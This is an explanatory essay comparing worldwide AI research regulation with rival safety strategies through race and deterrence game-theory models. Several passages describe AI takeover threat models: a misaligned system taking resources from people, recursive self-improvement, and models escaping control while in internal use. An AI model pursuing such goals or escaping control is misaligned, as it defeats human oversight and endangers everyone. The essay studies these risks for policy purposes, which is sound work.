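# Does Worldwide Safety Regulation of AI Research Work? The Evidence, Compared with Other Safety Strategies

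## What worldwide regulation of AI research means and what it is compared with

Worldwide regulation of AI research means binding safety rules on the research or development of artificial intelligence (AI) that cover every country able to do the dangerous work. States could make such rules by signing a treaty or passing matching national laws, but so far they have done neither. Supporters fear a global catastrophe in which humans lose control of AI or someone uses it to do mass harm. Opponents doubt that states would agree or that developers would obey, and some expect the rules to make matters worse. Both sides can point to other strategies, such as company promises, research on how to make AI safe, limits on the sale of chips, and threats between states, so judging regulation always involves comparing it with the alternatives.

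### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

One danger is that people will misuse AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and that attackers might use code-writing models to build cyberweapons.

Loss of control could happen because developers train a modern AI model on examples and feedback instead of writing out what it will do. They then test it, but the tests cover only some of the situations it will meet, so the model can end up pursuing something slightly different from what its makers wanted. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, so a very capable system with a wrong goal could take resources from people without malice.

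*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) describes three ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability at most kinds of task, could gain power quickly. Cheap hardware might already exist when the right software is written, so that someone could run millions of copies at once. Machines might design faster machines. Or an AI might improve its own software repeatedly, using each improvement to find the next. If this took a few years or less (a "hard takeoff"), governments would need to have rules in place beforehand. In a slower "soft takeoff", they could correct mistakes along the way.

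Estimates of how likely any of this is rest on judgement, and expert opinion varies widely. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, cited surveys of thousands of AI researchers that put at 19 percent the chance of losing control of advanced AI and suffering human extinction or something comparably bad as a result. The law professor John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that this fear was overblown because machines will not have gone through the evolution that gave humans their urge to dominate. He thought the remaining danger was indifference to human welfare, which programmers can correct more easily than malice. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described how a series of incidents and warnings had pushed self-improving AI to the centre of public attention by September 2026, though he thought the industry's competing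 incentives could still prevent a slowdown.

### What a rule could bind

AI progress depends on data, algorithms and compute. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models, or the amount of calculation this hardware performs. Regulators could target compute, particular training runs, the release of finished models, or research projects.

Compute attracts the most interest because it is physical. The essay *Keep the Future Human* bases its case for hard limits on the claim that compute is far easier to control than software. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals that had appeared since 2023 and found that most would regulate any training run above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold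 difference. Some drafts have several tiers. For example, Tolga Bilge's would allow training above 10²³ FLOP only inside a joint international laboratory and would forbid it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. A threshold like this serves as a first filter. More training compute tends to bring more capability, but this is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so every draft has to provide for revising its thresholds.

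A rule on release would apply later, when a developer wants to sell or publish a model. The developer would first have to show, usually through tests for dangerous capabilities, that the model is safe enough. Scholefield and colleagues doubt that present tests can reliably show this, since small changes in how a tester words a question can change the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has also said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A release rule also does nothing to stop thieves from copying a model, or the model from escaping control, while its developer is still using it in-house.

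Rules on research reach furthest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) includes them in its draft treaty because better algorithms could still make AI more capable even if large training runs were forbidden. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and a novel method would count as evidence of forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance with such a ban, and extends the ban to work that would undermine inspections, such as ways of spreading one training run over many sites. It does not settle which research states should restrict.

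The legal form is a separate choice. A national law binds developers within that country's jurisdiction and those abroad who want to sell there. Matching national laws would bind more developers without a treaty, but each country could repeal its own. Under a treaty, states are obliged to one another to follow the rule, and they can add verification (ways to check that other parties are keeping the agreement) and an enforcement mechanism (a penalty for any party that breaks it). Existing laws are national or regional, and diplomacy is at an early stage, although the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put catastrophic AI risk at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between the US and Chinese presidents.

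### Where the comparison comes from

Sotala and Yampolskiy were the first to compare regulation systematically with other safety strategies. Their 82-page report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had more than 250 references, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published a version in 2015. They sorted the field's ideas into constraints that engineers put around an AGI, constraints they build into it, and action by society. They listed five options for action by society.

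The first alternative was to do nothing, on the view that AGI is remote or harmless. They replied that an asteroid impact that threatens civilisation has perhaps a 0.1 percent chance of happening in a century, yet most people still think the risk is worth studying. The second was to integrate AGIs into society through law, trade and good example. They objected that somebody would have to restrain any AGIs that never adopted humane values, and that in the long run only safe AGIs could do so. They also considered enhancing humans to keep pace with AGI, for instance by copying minds into computers, and giving up the technology altogether, which they called relinquishment. They rejected relinquishment outright because they knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology.

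Some proposals would regulate research itself. Yampolskiy proposed review boards like those that universities use for medical and social research, with powers ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, wanted an American federal board that would examine dangerous projects and forbid those that put human survival at undue risk. *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (Wilson, 2013), written by a lawyer, gave the most detailed plan, a single treaty covering AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology. A body of experts would decide when the evidence gave "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. Every member state would then have to regulate or suspend the work, and the burden of rebutting the concern would fall on its proponents. The experts could demand permits,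 impose laboratory rules, ban whole lines of work, and punish violators even where no harm had followed. Where nobody could estimate the odds of disaster, states would still have to take precautions of modest cost, such as requiring an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons.

The survey contrasts these plans with McGinnis's proposal to leave AI research unregulated and fund the safe kind. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would award grants to projects that advance AI and its safeguards together, as the US National Institutes of Health do in medicine. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. McGinnis hoped that safe AI with a head start would help people find defences against unsafe AI, but he admitted that this was not guaranteed. Unlike a treaty, the plan doesn't need rivals' consent, which is a real advantage. But it gives no control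 over developers who ignore the results, and Sotala and Yampolskiy insist that making some AGIs safe is not enough if others can still do great damage.

Review boards and grants could both serve differential technological progress, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Applied to AI, it means that knowledge of how to make systems safe should stay ahead of knowledge of how to make them powerful. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that nobody can reliably tell which work belongs in which category. Some writers even wanted to speed up AGI development while hardware was still primitive, so that progress would be gradual.

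They were "generally supportive of regulation" because states had regulated many other technologies internationally and an AGI arms race looked like one of the worst possible outcomes, but they said the most effective approach remained unclear. They based their support on arguments and did not measure the effects of any rule.

### The case for a common rule

A country can regulate its own developers strictly and still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere, which is why Ho and colleagues suspect that national regulation may fail even inside the country that adopts it. Incidents in which a model from one country does serious damage in others would strengthen this argument, and evidence that domestic law has contained harm from AI would weaken it.

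Each developer also bears only part of the risk it adds. Suppose that haste brings a developer a gain *G* and raises the chance of catastrophe by *p*, and that a catastrophe would do the world *L* in harm, of which the developer bears a fraction *s*. Haste benefits the developer whenever *G* is greater than *s × p × L*, but it benefits the world only if *G* plus everyone else's gains is greater than *p × L*. When *s* is small, there are many cases in which a sensible company does what is bad for everyone else. Such companies would probably cut testing when a rival draws close. If they held their safety effort steady under pressure, fear for their own survival or reputation might already be keeping them careful.

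Worldwide regulation could also ease the fear of being overtaken. In a race, each developer gains from arriving first and so has a reason to skimp on safety, and any developer that slows down alone loses ground. A common rule that limits every competitor at once removes that penalty. But Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is constrained too, so the benefit depends on verification. The 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. If governments believed that, they would have much less reason to cheat. Researchers use formal race models to work out when common rules help. Evidence that a common rule works this way would be developers or states that refuse to slow down alone but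 do slow down once their rivals must.

The last argument is that rules could hold back capability while safety research advances steadily, narrowing the gap between them. A moratorium (an agreed or ordered halt) could last until the gap closes. This argument fails if safety researchers need the newest models to learn anything useful. It is weaker if chips accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capability afterward (a compute overhang). The key measurement is how much safety work researchers do in a year without more capable models to study.

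### The case against

Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that a single non-cooperating nation might cause a catastrophe, and they note that states have struggled to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change. How much this matters depends on who stays outside the agreement. If the most advanced country outside it is three years behind, a worldwide rule can still provide about three years of extra time. Judging such a rule therefore requires knowing how many states and companies can do the dangerous work and how far apart they are in capability.

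AI work may also be easier to hide than a nuclear programme. A bomb needs heavy infrastructure, McGinnis wrote, while AI research "can be done in a garage", by institutions no richer than colleges, along many different routes. The economist James Miller, whom the survey cites, expected most nations to break a treaty for this reason. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time, do not fit McGinnis's description, because their training runs fill data centres. But Ho and colleagues report that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years, and McGinnis's argument would become stronger each year that a treaty lasts. How easily AI work could be hidden would depend on how fast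 that cost falls and on the smallest secret project that inspectors or spies could detect.

The survey also cites an objection from Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, two AGI researchers, that no clear line separates AGI from narrow AI. A regulator who cannot define dangerous research will either ban too much or miss some dangerous projects. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by one of the drafters of recent treaties, concedes that telling benign from dangerous AI activity is hard. A simple test would be to give independent experts the same project descriptions, ask which ones fall under a given ban, and measure how often they agree.

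If one country restrains its AI research, a less careful one may take the lead. McGinnis believed that if the United States gave up AI, rogue states would have more reason to pursue it, and the whole world would lose. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI do not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good argument against giving up safety rules to win a permanent lead, but a weaker answer to McGinnis, because when the gap is so small, even a short pause by one side could put the other in front. To judge that risk, we would need to know whether the runner-up is less careful and how fast it moves when the leader slows.

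Interest groups may capture the rules. Established firms stand to gain from speeding up some kinds of AI and slowing down others, and they lobby for rules that would do this. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* rules out any new regulatory apparatus that might concentrate power in a few companies because of this danger. Signs of capture would include thresholds and exemptions that suit the largest developers, and smaller developers leaving the field.

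Delaying AI research also postpones its benefits, which could include advances in medicine and help for disabled people. McGinnis expected AI to help society foresee other dangers and make good policy about them. Abiri denies that regulation must slow innovation and points to environmental standards, which he says helped create new car makers. Those standards regulated how companies built cars but didn't halt production, so the example supports safety requirements better than it supports a moratorium. Comparing output and investment in industries before and after strict rules took effect would show how much such rules usually slow an industry.

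### When a rule counts as effective

Writers on both sides often argue about whether regulation "works" while meaning different things. A rule lowers the risk of catastrophe only through a chain of four links:

1. States adopt the rule.
2. Governments and developers obey it.
3. Obedience changes the pace of AI development or the care that developers take.
4. Total risk falls, after one counts displacement, the movement of restricted work to places or actors that the rule does not reach.

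A chain of four links can be likely to fail even when each link is likely to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all four held would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Even this makes the rule look slightly better than it is, because if a link fails, the rule can leave the world worse off than having no rule, for example when honest developers slow down and cheats carry on.

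Scher and colleagues worry first about adoption. They say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments might need an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces everyone, and feared that full AGI might follow it before negotiators could finish a treaty. Compliance depends on verification and penalties. In the current drafts, the penalties start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with the destruction of a violator's infrastructure. Compliance also depends on researchers' attitudes, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expected rules to fail if researchers followed only the letter of them and privately considered them a nuisance.

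The third link is the easiest to misjudge. States that already intend to be careful are the most likely to sign a treaty, so they might have been just as careful without it. This selection effect is a problem for nearly every study of international agreements. Wilson gave an example of displacement from another field. When the United States considered banning human cloning, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to do his cloning in Mexico or Japan. Everyone in the United States could have obeyed the ban while the same work went ahead abroad.

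### The rival strategies

The alternatives have to pass the same four links, and each tends to break at a different one.

Company pledges are voluntary public commitments with no legal penalty for breaking them, and a company can adopt or drop one quickly. Unilateral restraint means one developer or state slows down by itself. This requires no agreement from others, but competitors remain free to continue.

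Technical safety research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, or to detect when they don't. McGinnis favors national funding for it, and Ho and colleagues have outlined an international project for it. Its weakness is that a finding protects only those who use it.

Chip controls restrict who may buy advanced chips or the machines that make them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already limit such sales to China. These controls slow AI research in the target country without its consent, but they don't by themselves make the countries that impose them more careful.

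Open publication means releasing methods, code or whole models so that many people can look for faults and no group holds the technology alone. Goertzel and Pitt preferred an open-source approach over regulation. A drawback of open publication is that careless and malicious people also get access to what is released.

Under deterrence, a state threatens to sabotage or attack a rival's project if the project comes too close to a dangerous capability. This requires no treaty, but each side must know how far the other has got. Miller described a possible failure in which a nation that was losing the race decided that a nuclear first strike was worth the retaliation.

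## Game theory: when common rules beat a race, and when they backfire

The case for a common rule rests on the claim that developers would take more care if their rivals had to take care too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show whether that claim follows from a given set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions fit real companies and governments. Several race models reach different results, mostly because they make different assumptions about who suffers in a disaster and what competitors can see of one another.

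### A race in which recklessness can win

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

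Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much talent and resources matter. Skimping on safety can add at most one point to a team's score, so it decides the race when *μ* is small and hardly matters when *μ* is large.

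The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. But it also adds *ε* of disaster risk in the share 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when *se/μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

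*s = μ/(en)*, and a chance of disaster of 1 − *μ/(en)*,

or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

When two teams race with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. A rule that forced both to *s* = 1 would prevent disaster without changing either team's chance of winning, which would double each team's expected payoff to 0.5. If one team adopted complete safety while the other stayed at 0.5, the safer team would win only one race in eight, and its expected payoff would halve to 0.125.

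Both teams prefer the rule to the race, but each would still cheat if nobody checked. Against a rival that obeys, a team does best by secretly lowering its safety to about 0.82. This raises its own payoff from 0.50 to 0.54, cuts the rival's to 0.33 and brings back a 12 percent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s = x/(en − e + 1)*, up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en − e* + 1)] as long as *μ* is below *en − e* + 1. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's margin *Δ* over the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to *s − Δ*. Winning would then be worth *s − Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is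 worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking once *es* is no larger than *Δ*, so the leader can keep a safety level of *Δ/e* without being overtaken. For *μ* below *e*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)].

These formulas, and their counterparts for larger *μ*, give the following chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
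|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, which favours merging projects, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and the importance of capability *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because weak teams take more risks but rarely win against four others.

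Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, which is a problem for proposals to put inspectors in every data centre. This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners, because it has no later chance to reward the rival for restraint or punish it for taking risks.

### When safety rules do harm

In that model nobody benefits from getting AI sooner. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) added such a benefit in *To regulate or not*, and found that regulation can then make people worse off. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better, with occasional mistakes and experiments, instead of calculating an equilibrium.

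Developers meet in pairs and race through *W* rounds of work. Each round brings a small benefit *b*, and finishing first brings a large prize *B*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* a setback wipes out everything it has earned. Others may discover its unsafe conduct in any round, and then it earns nothing for that round. Some developers always act safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move.

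When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Suppose that unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work but carries a 60 percent risk of losing the prize. Payoffs are the rate at which prize money comes in, where a safe developer who takes the whole prize gets 1. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe ones reach it sooner but keep it only 40 percent of the time, so they get 0.3 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 0.6, and the safe one gets nothing. Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but when both are unsafe they each get 0.3 instead of 0.5.

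Developers do better if all of them are safe than if all are reckless when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*. But safe conduct spreads by imitation only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. The range between them is the "dilemma zone", where developers choose the conduct that is worse for all of them, so a rule would help. Above 78 percent, they behave safely out of self-interest and a rule changes nothing. The range below 33 percent is the "innovation zone", where the population as a whole gains more from speed than it loses in setbacks, so a rule that slowed everyone would do harm. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone widens and the zone where developers behave safely without a rule disappears, because a single reckless team can win the race.

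In a long race, the steady income from each round matters more than a distant prize. Safe conduct then mostly spreads without intervention, and the chance that unsafe conduct is detected matters more than speed. For some low and intermediate risks, Han and colleagues would loosen monitoring to encourage more risk-taking.

This warning is reasonable for ordinary AI products but a poor guide to catastrophic risks. At a speed of 1.5, a 20 percent chance of disaster falls inside the innovation zone, since 0.8 × 1.5 is more than 1. That could be a good bet if the worst outcome is a failed product, but it is a terrible one if the disaster kills people who never entered the race. The model doesn't count their losses. Han's group also ran a version in which a setback hits every racer, and their thresholds for the short race held, but a racer in that version still can't lose more than its own winnings.

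A developer's place in the supply chain can matter too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a provider that sells a model and firms that build products on it. Requiring the provider to spend a moderate minimum on safety always helps as long as those firms also spend on safety. Once they have stopped, the requirement helps only if competition is not too fierce or the provider has little bargaining power.

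### Commitments with a penalty

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a rule that would work in the dilemma zone without doing harm in the innovation zone. They began with blanket punishment, which slows down anyone who takes risks. When punishment is easy to inflict and severe, it makes safe conduct common in the dilemma zone, but it also suppresses much of the risk-taking that would have benefited everyone. A regulator who knew the true risk and the true speed advantage could punish only where necessary, but nobody knows these numbers for a new technology until it is widely used.

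Their solution lets developers choose whether to be bound. Before the race, two developers can promise each other to act safely, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. The partner or an outside institution punishes anyone who breaks it, while anyone who declines may take risks openly without a penalty. In the dilemma zone, at intermediate risk, the strategy that spreads is to make the promise, keep it with others who make it, punish those who break it, and act unsafely against anyone who declines. With the payoffs above, and leaving aside the small cost of arranging the promise, two developers who follow this strategy get 0.5 each. Against an open risk-taker they get 0.3, the same as open risk-takers get from each other, so they never fall behind. At low risk, open risk-takers prevail, which avoids the over-regulation. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent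 Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the three arrangements and finds that only sanctions that follow a commitment reduce recklessness in the dilemma zone without affecting the innovation zone.

This result depends on the sanction, so it doesn't support company pledges that lack one. A developer that promised safety and then cheated would collect 0.6 if its partner could not respond. A heavy penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest partner by 0.3, the partner still moves at 0.7 and stays ahead. If punishing slows it by a full unit, the partner stops, and in simulations cheats begin to appear. Developers can choose whether to join the scheme but are punished if they join and break its rules, so it is closer to an optional treaty with penalties than to a pledge without them. Such a treaty also shares the scheme's weakness, which is that signatories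 act unsafely whenever they face a developer that stayed out.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without any government making them.

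In the model, two firms each choose a speed of advance between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, and racing means moving at full speed.

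The results depend on an "effective hazard" *λ*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, danger. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α − β*). If one firm slows to the pace of safety while its rival races on, its own profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)*α*. These two quantities are the cutoffs:

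- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α − β*), perpetual racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. The firms would rather race together than pace together.
- When *λ* lies between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down.

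With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example at *λ* = 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing, so the race continues.

A common rule would serve a different purpose in each case. In the middle range, both firms already want to do what the rule requires, so its main purpose is to assure each that the other will comply. At low hazard they don't want to, and under a further condition on how heavily they discount the future, even the threat of retaliation can't restrain them. Governments would have to force them, and the justification would be harm to outsiders, which these firms ignore. At high hazard the firms can restrain themselves, but only if they start close enough to the threshold.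 If the frontier is already far above it, the leader would lose so much growth by waiting that it races forever. Anyone who says that safety must "catch up" presumably thinks the frontier is above the threshold now, so this exception deserves more attention than the optimistic headline result.

Safety research makes restraint easier because both cutoffs shrink as *g* rises. In the example, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2 at *g* = 0.9. Patience also makes restraint easier.

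Other models give less reason to expect self-interest to slow a race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a race model by Tan (2025) in which a misaligned AI harms the leader and the follower equally. That harm cancels out when a player compares coming first with coming second, so players keep racing even when the race has negative value for them. The models differ on whether one developer can reduce the danger by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader can, because the danger depends on the most advanced system in existence. A developer with a rival close behind has much less reason to think that stopping would reduce the danger. Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), uses a calibrated model to estimate how much each motive adds to the speed of a race.

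Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's internal capability becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create danger, only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead afterwards. At intermediate hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.6 time units. One unit is the time a racing firm needs to raise its own profits about sevenfold. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag falls to 0.09 units. Firms can sustain pacing at high hazard however long the lag, but they can't at low hazard, however short it is.

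Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, and Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy does. Both can be right, because the effect of knowledge depends on whether competitors can respond to each other. A team that chooses only once is tempted to take more risk when it knows a rival is close. When firms can respond later, seeing a rival speed up allows them to retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation deters both from speeding up. Safety rules are more like this second case. Inspectors would still do well to report whether each side is complying without revealing more than they must about how close it is to the goal, as outside evaluators working inside a company might do.

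### Why a state might want a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether states would gain by defecting from a moratorium depends on how much they fear a catastrophe. Critics of a moratorium usually say that each state would gain. In the paper's model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide whether to race toward superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all economically relevant work) or to pause. A state that races and wins has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses has none. The paper sets *r* at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers.

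A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. *W* is the winner's advantage, and *W* = 1 means the winner takes everything. *C* can be larger than 1, so a state may consider catastrophe far worse than defeat. Armstrong's teams could not hold this view, because at full enmity they rated the two as equal. Racing also raises a state's chance of winning, and raises it more when technological uncertainty *σ* is low.

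Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states do the same thing. A state will keep a pause that its rival is also keeping if

*C* ≥ (*W/r*)(1 − exp(−*r/σ*))*q* − 1.

It will pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W/r*)(exp(*r/σ*) − 1)*q* − 1.

The formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | *C* needed to keep a mutual pause | *C* needed to pause while the rival races |
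|---|---|---|
| Even race, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Even race, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Even race, *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Frontrunner with a lead of 0.2, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | none | 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In an even race for the whole prize, two states can hold a pause if each thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. Below that ratio they race, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. A treaty is most likely to work in this range because neither state gains by racing against one that is really pausing, so proof that the other is pausing matters more than a penalty for racing. An uneven race can fail in a different way. If both states put *C* at 3 in the last example, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to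 overtake it.

The model makes a moratorium easier to reach than it would be in practice, so governments might not agree to one even though the threshold of 1.6 looks low for an event that might kill everyone. It assumes that a pause leads to complete safety, after which one of the states still wins. A pause that never ended, or that ended with the safety problem unsolved, would be worth less. The game also has only two players, who move once. The outcome also depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety summits since 2023 as signs that fear of losing control is growing, but concede that competition still dominates. A government gives up little by signing a summit declaration, so its signature is weak evidence that it would give up a lead.

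### Sabotage as a substitute for agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a deterrence plan that Hendrycks had published earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that any superpower would threaten to wreck a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. With some stabilising measures, such threats could settle into a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence.

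*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up in mutual deterrence by default. It describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. States have used sabotage like this before, as when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malicious code. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that mutual deterrence has an advantage over racing, because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up.

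The most detailed criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to stop frontier development much earlier. The paper checks the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds it weakest on the need for a red line that outsiders can monitor. Hendrycks suggested fully automated AI research as the line. But AI takes over research gradually, so a state can approach the line without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike, and once it crosses, the rival may have little time left to respond. Hendrycks and his coauthors reply that threats would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to see.

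It also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of those it could have reached, and AI chips are spread over many sites. In the tabletop exercises that the institute's critique draws on, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. If sabotage can only cause delay, a state that expects superintelligence to bring it world dominance may accept the delay, and its rival would have to threaten targets beyond AI to deter it. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better defences could make covert sabotage impossible and leave missile strikes as the only threat.

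Delaying both sides would still help if safety research continued in the meantime, which is how a slowdown helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But sabotage doesn't make either side more careful, and fear of it gives each side a reason to hide its work. Treaties also differ less from sabotage than they seem to, because current drafts allow for the destruction of a violator's data centres as a last resort. However, a treaty adds a definition of the violation that both sides have accepted, and inspectors who can look for one before anybody attacks.

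### The assumptions in dispute

Nearly all these models assume that the winner gets a large prize, but the size of that prize is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others' view that spies would soon erase any lead. Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap between American and Chinese systems support the second view for today's models, but they are weak evidence about an AI that improves itself within months. If leads are short-lived, agreement becomes easier. In the moratorium game, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves how much two evenly matched states must fear catastrophe to keep a mutual pause. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear to be racing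 toward superintelligence, in which case American talk of a race could start one.

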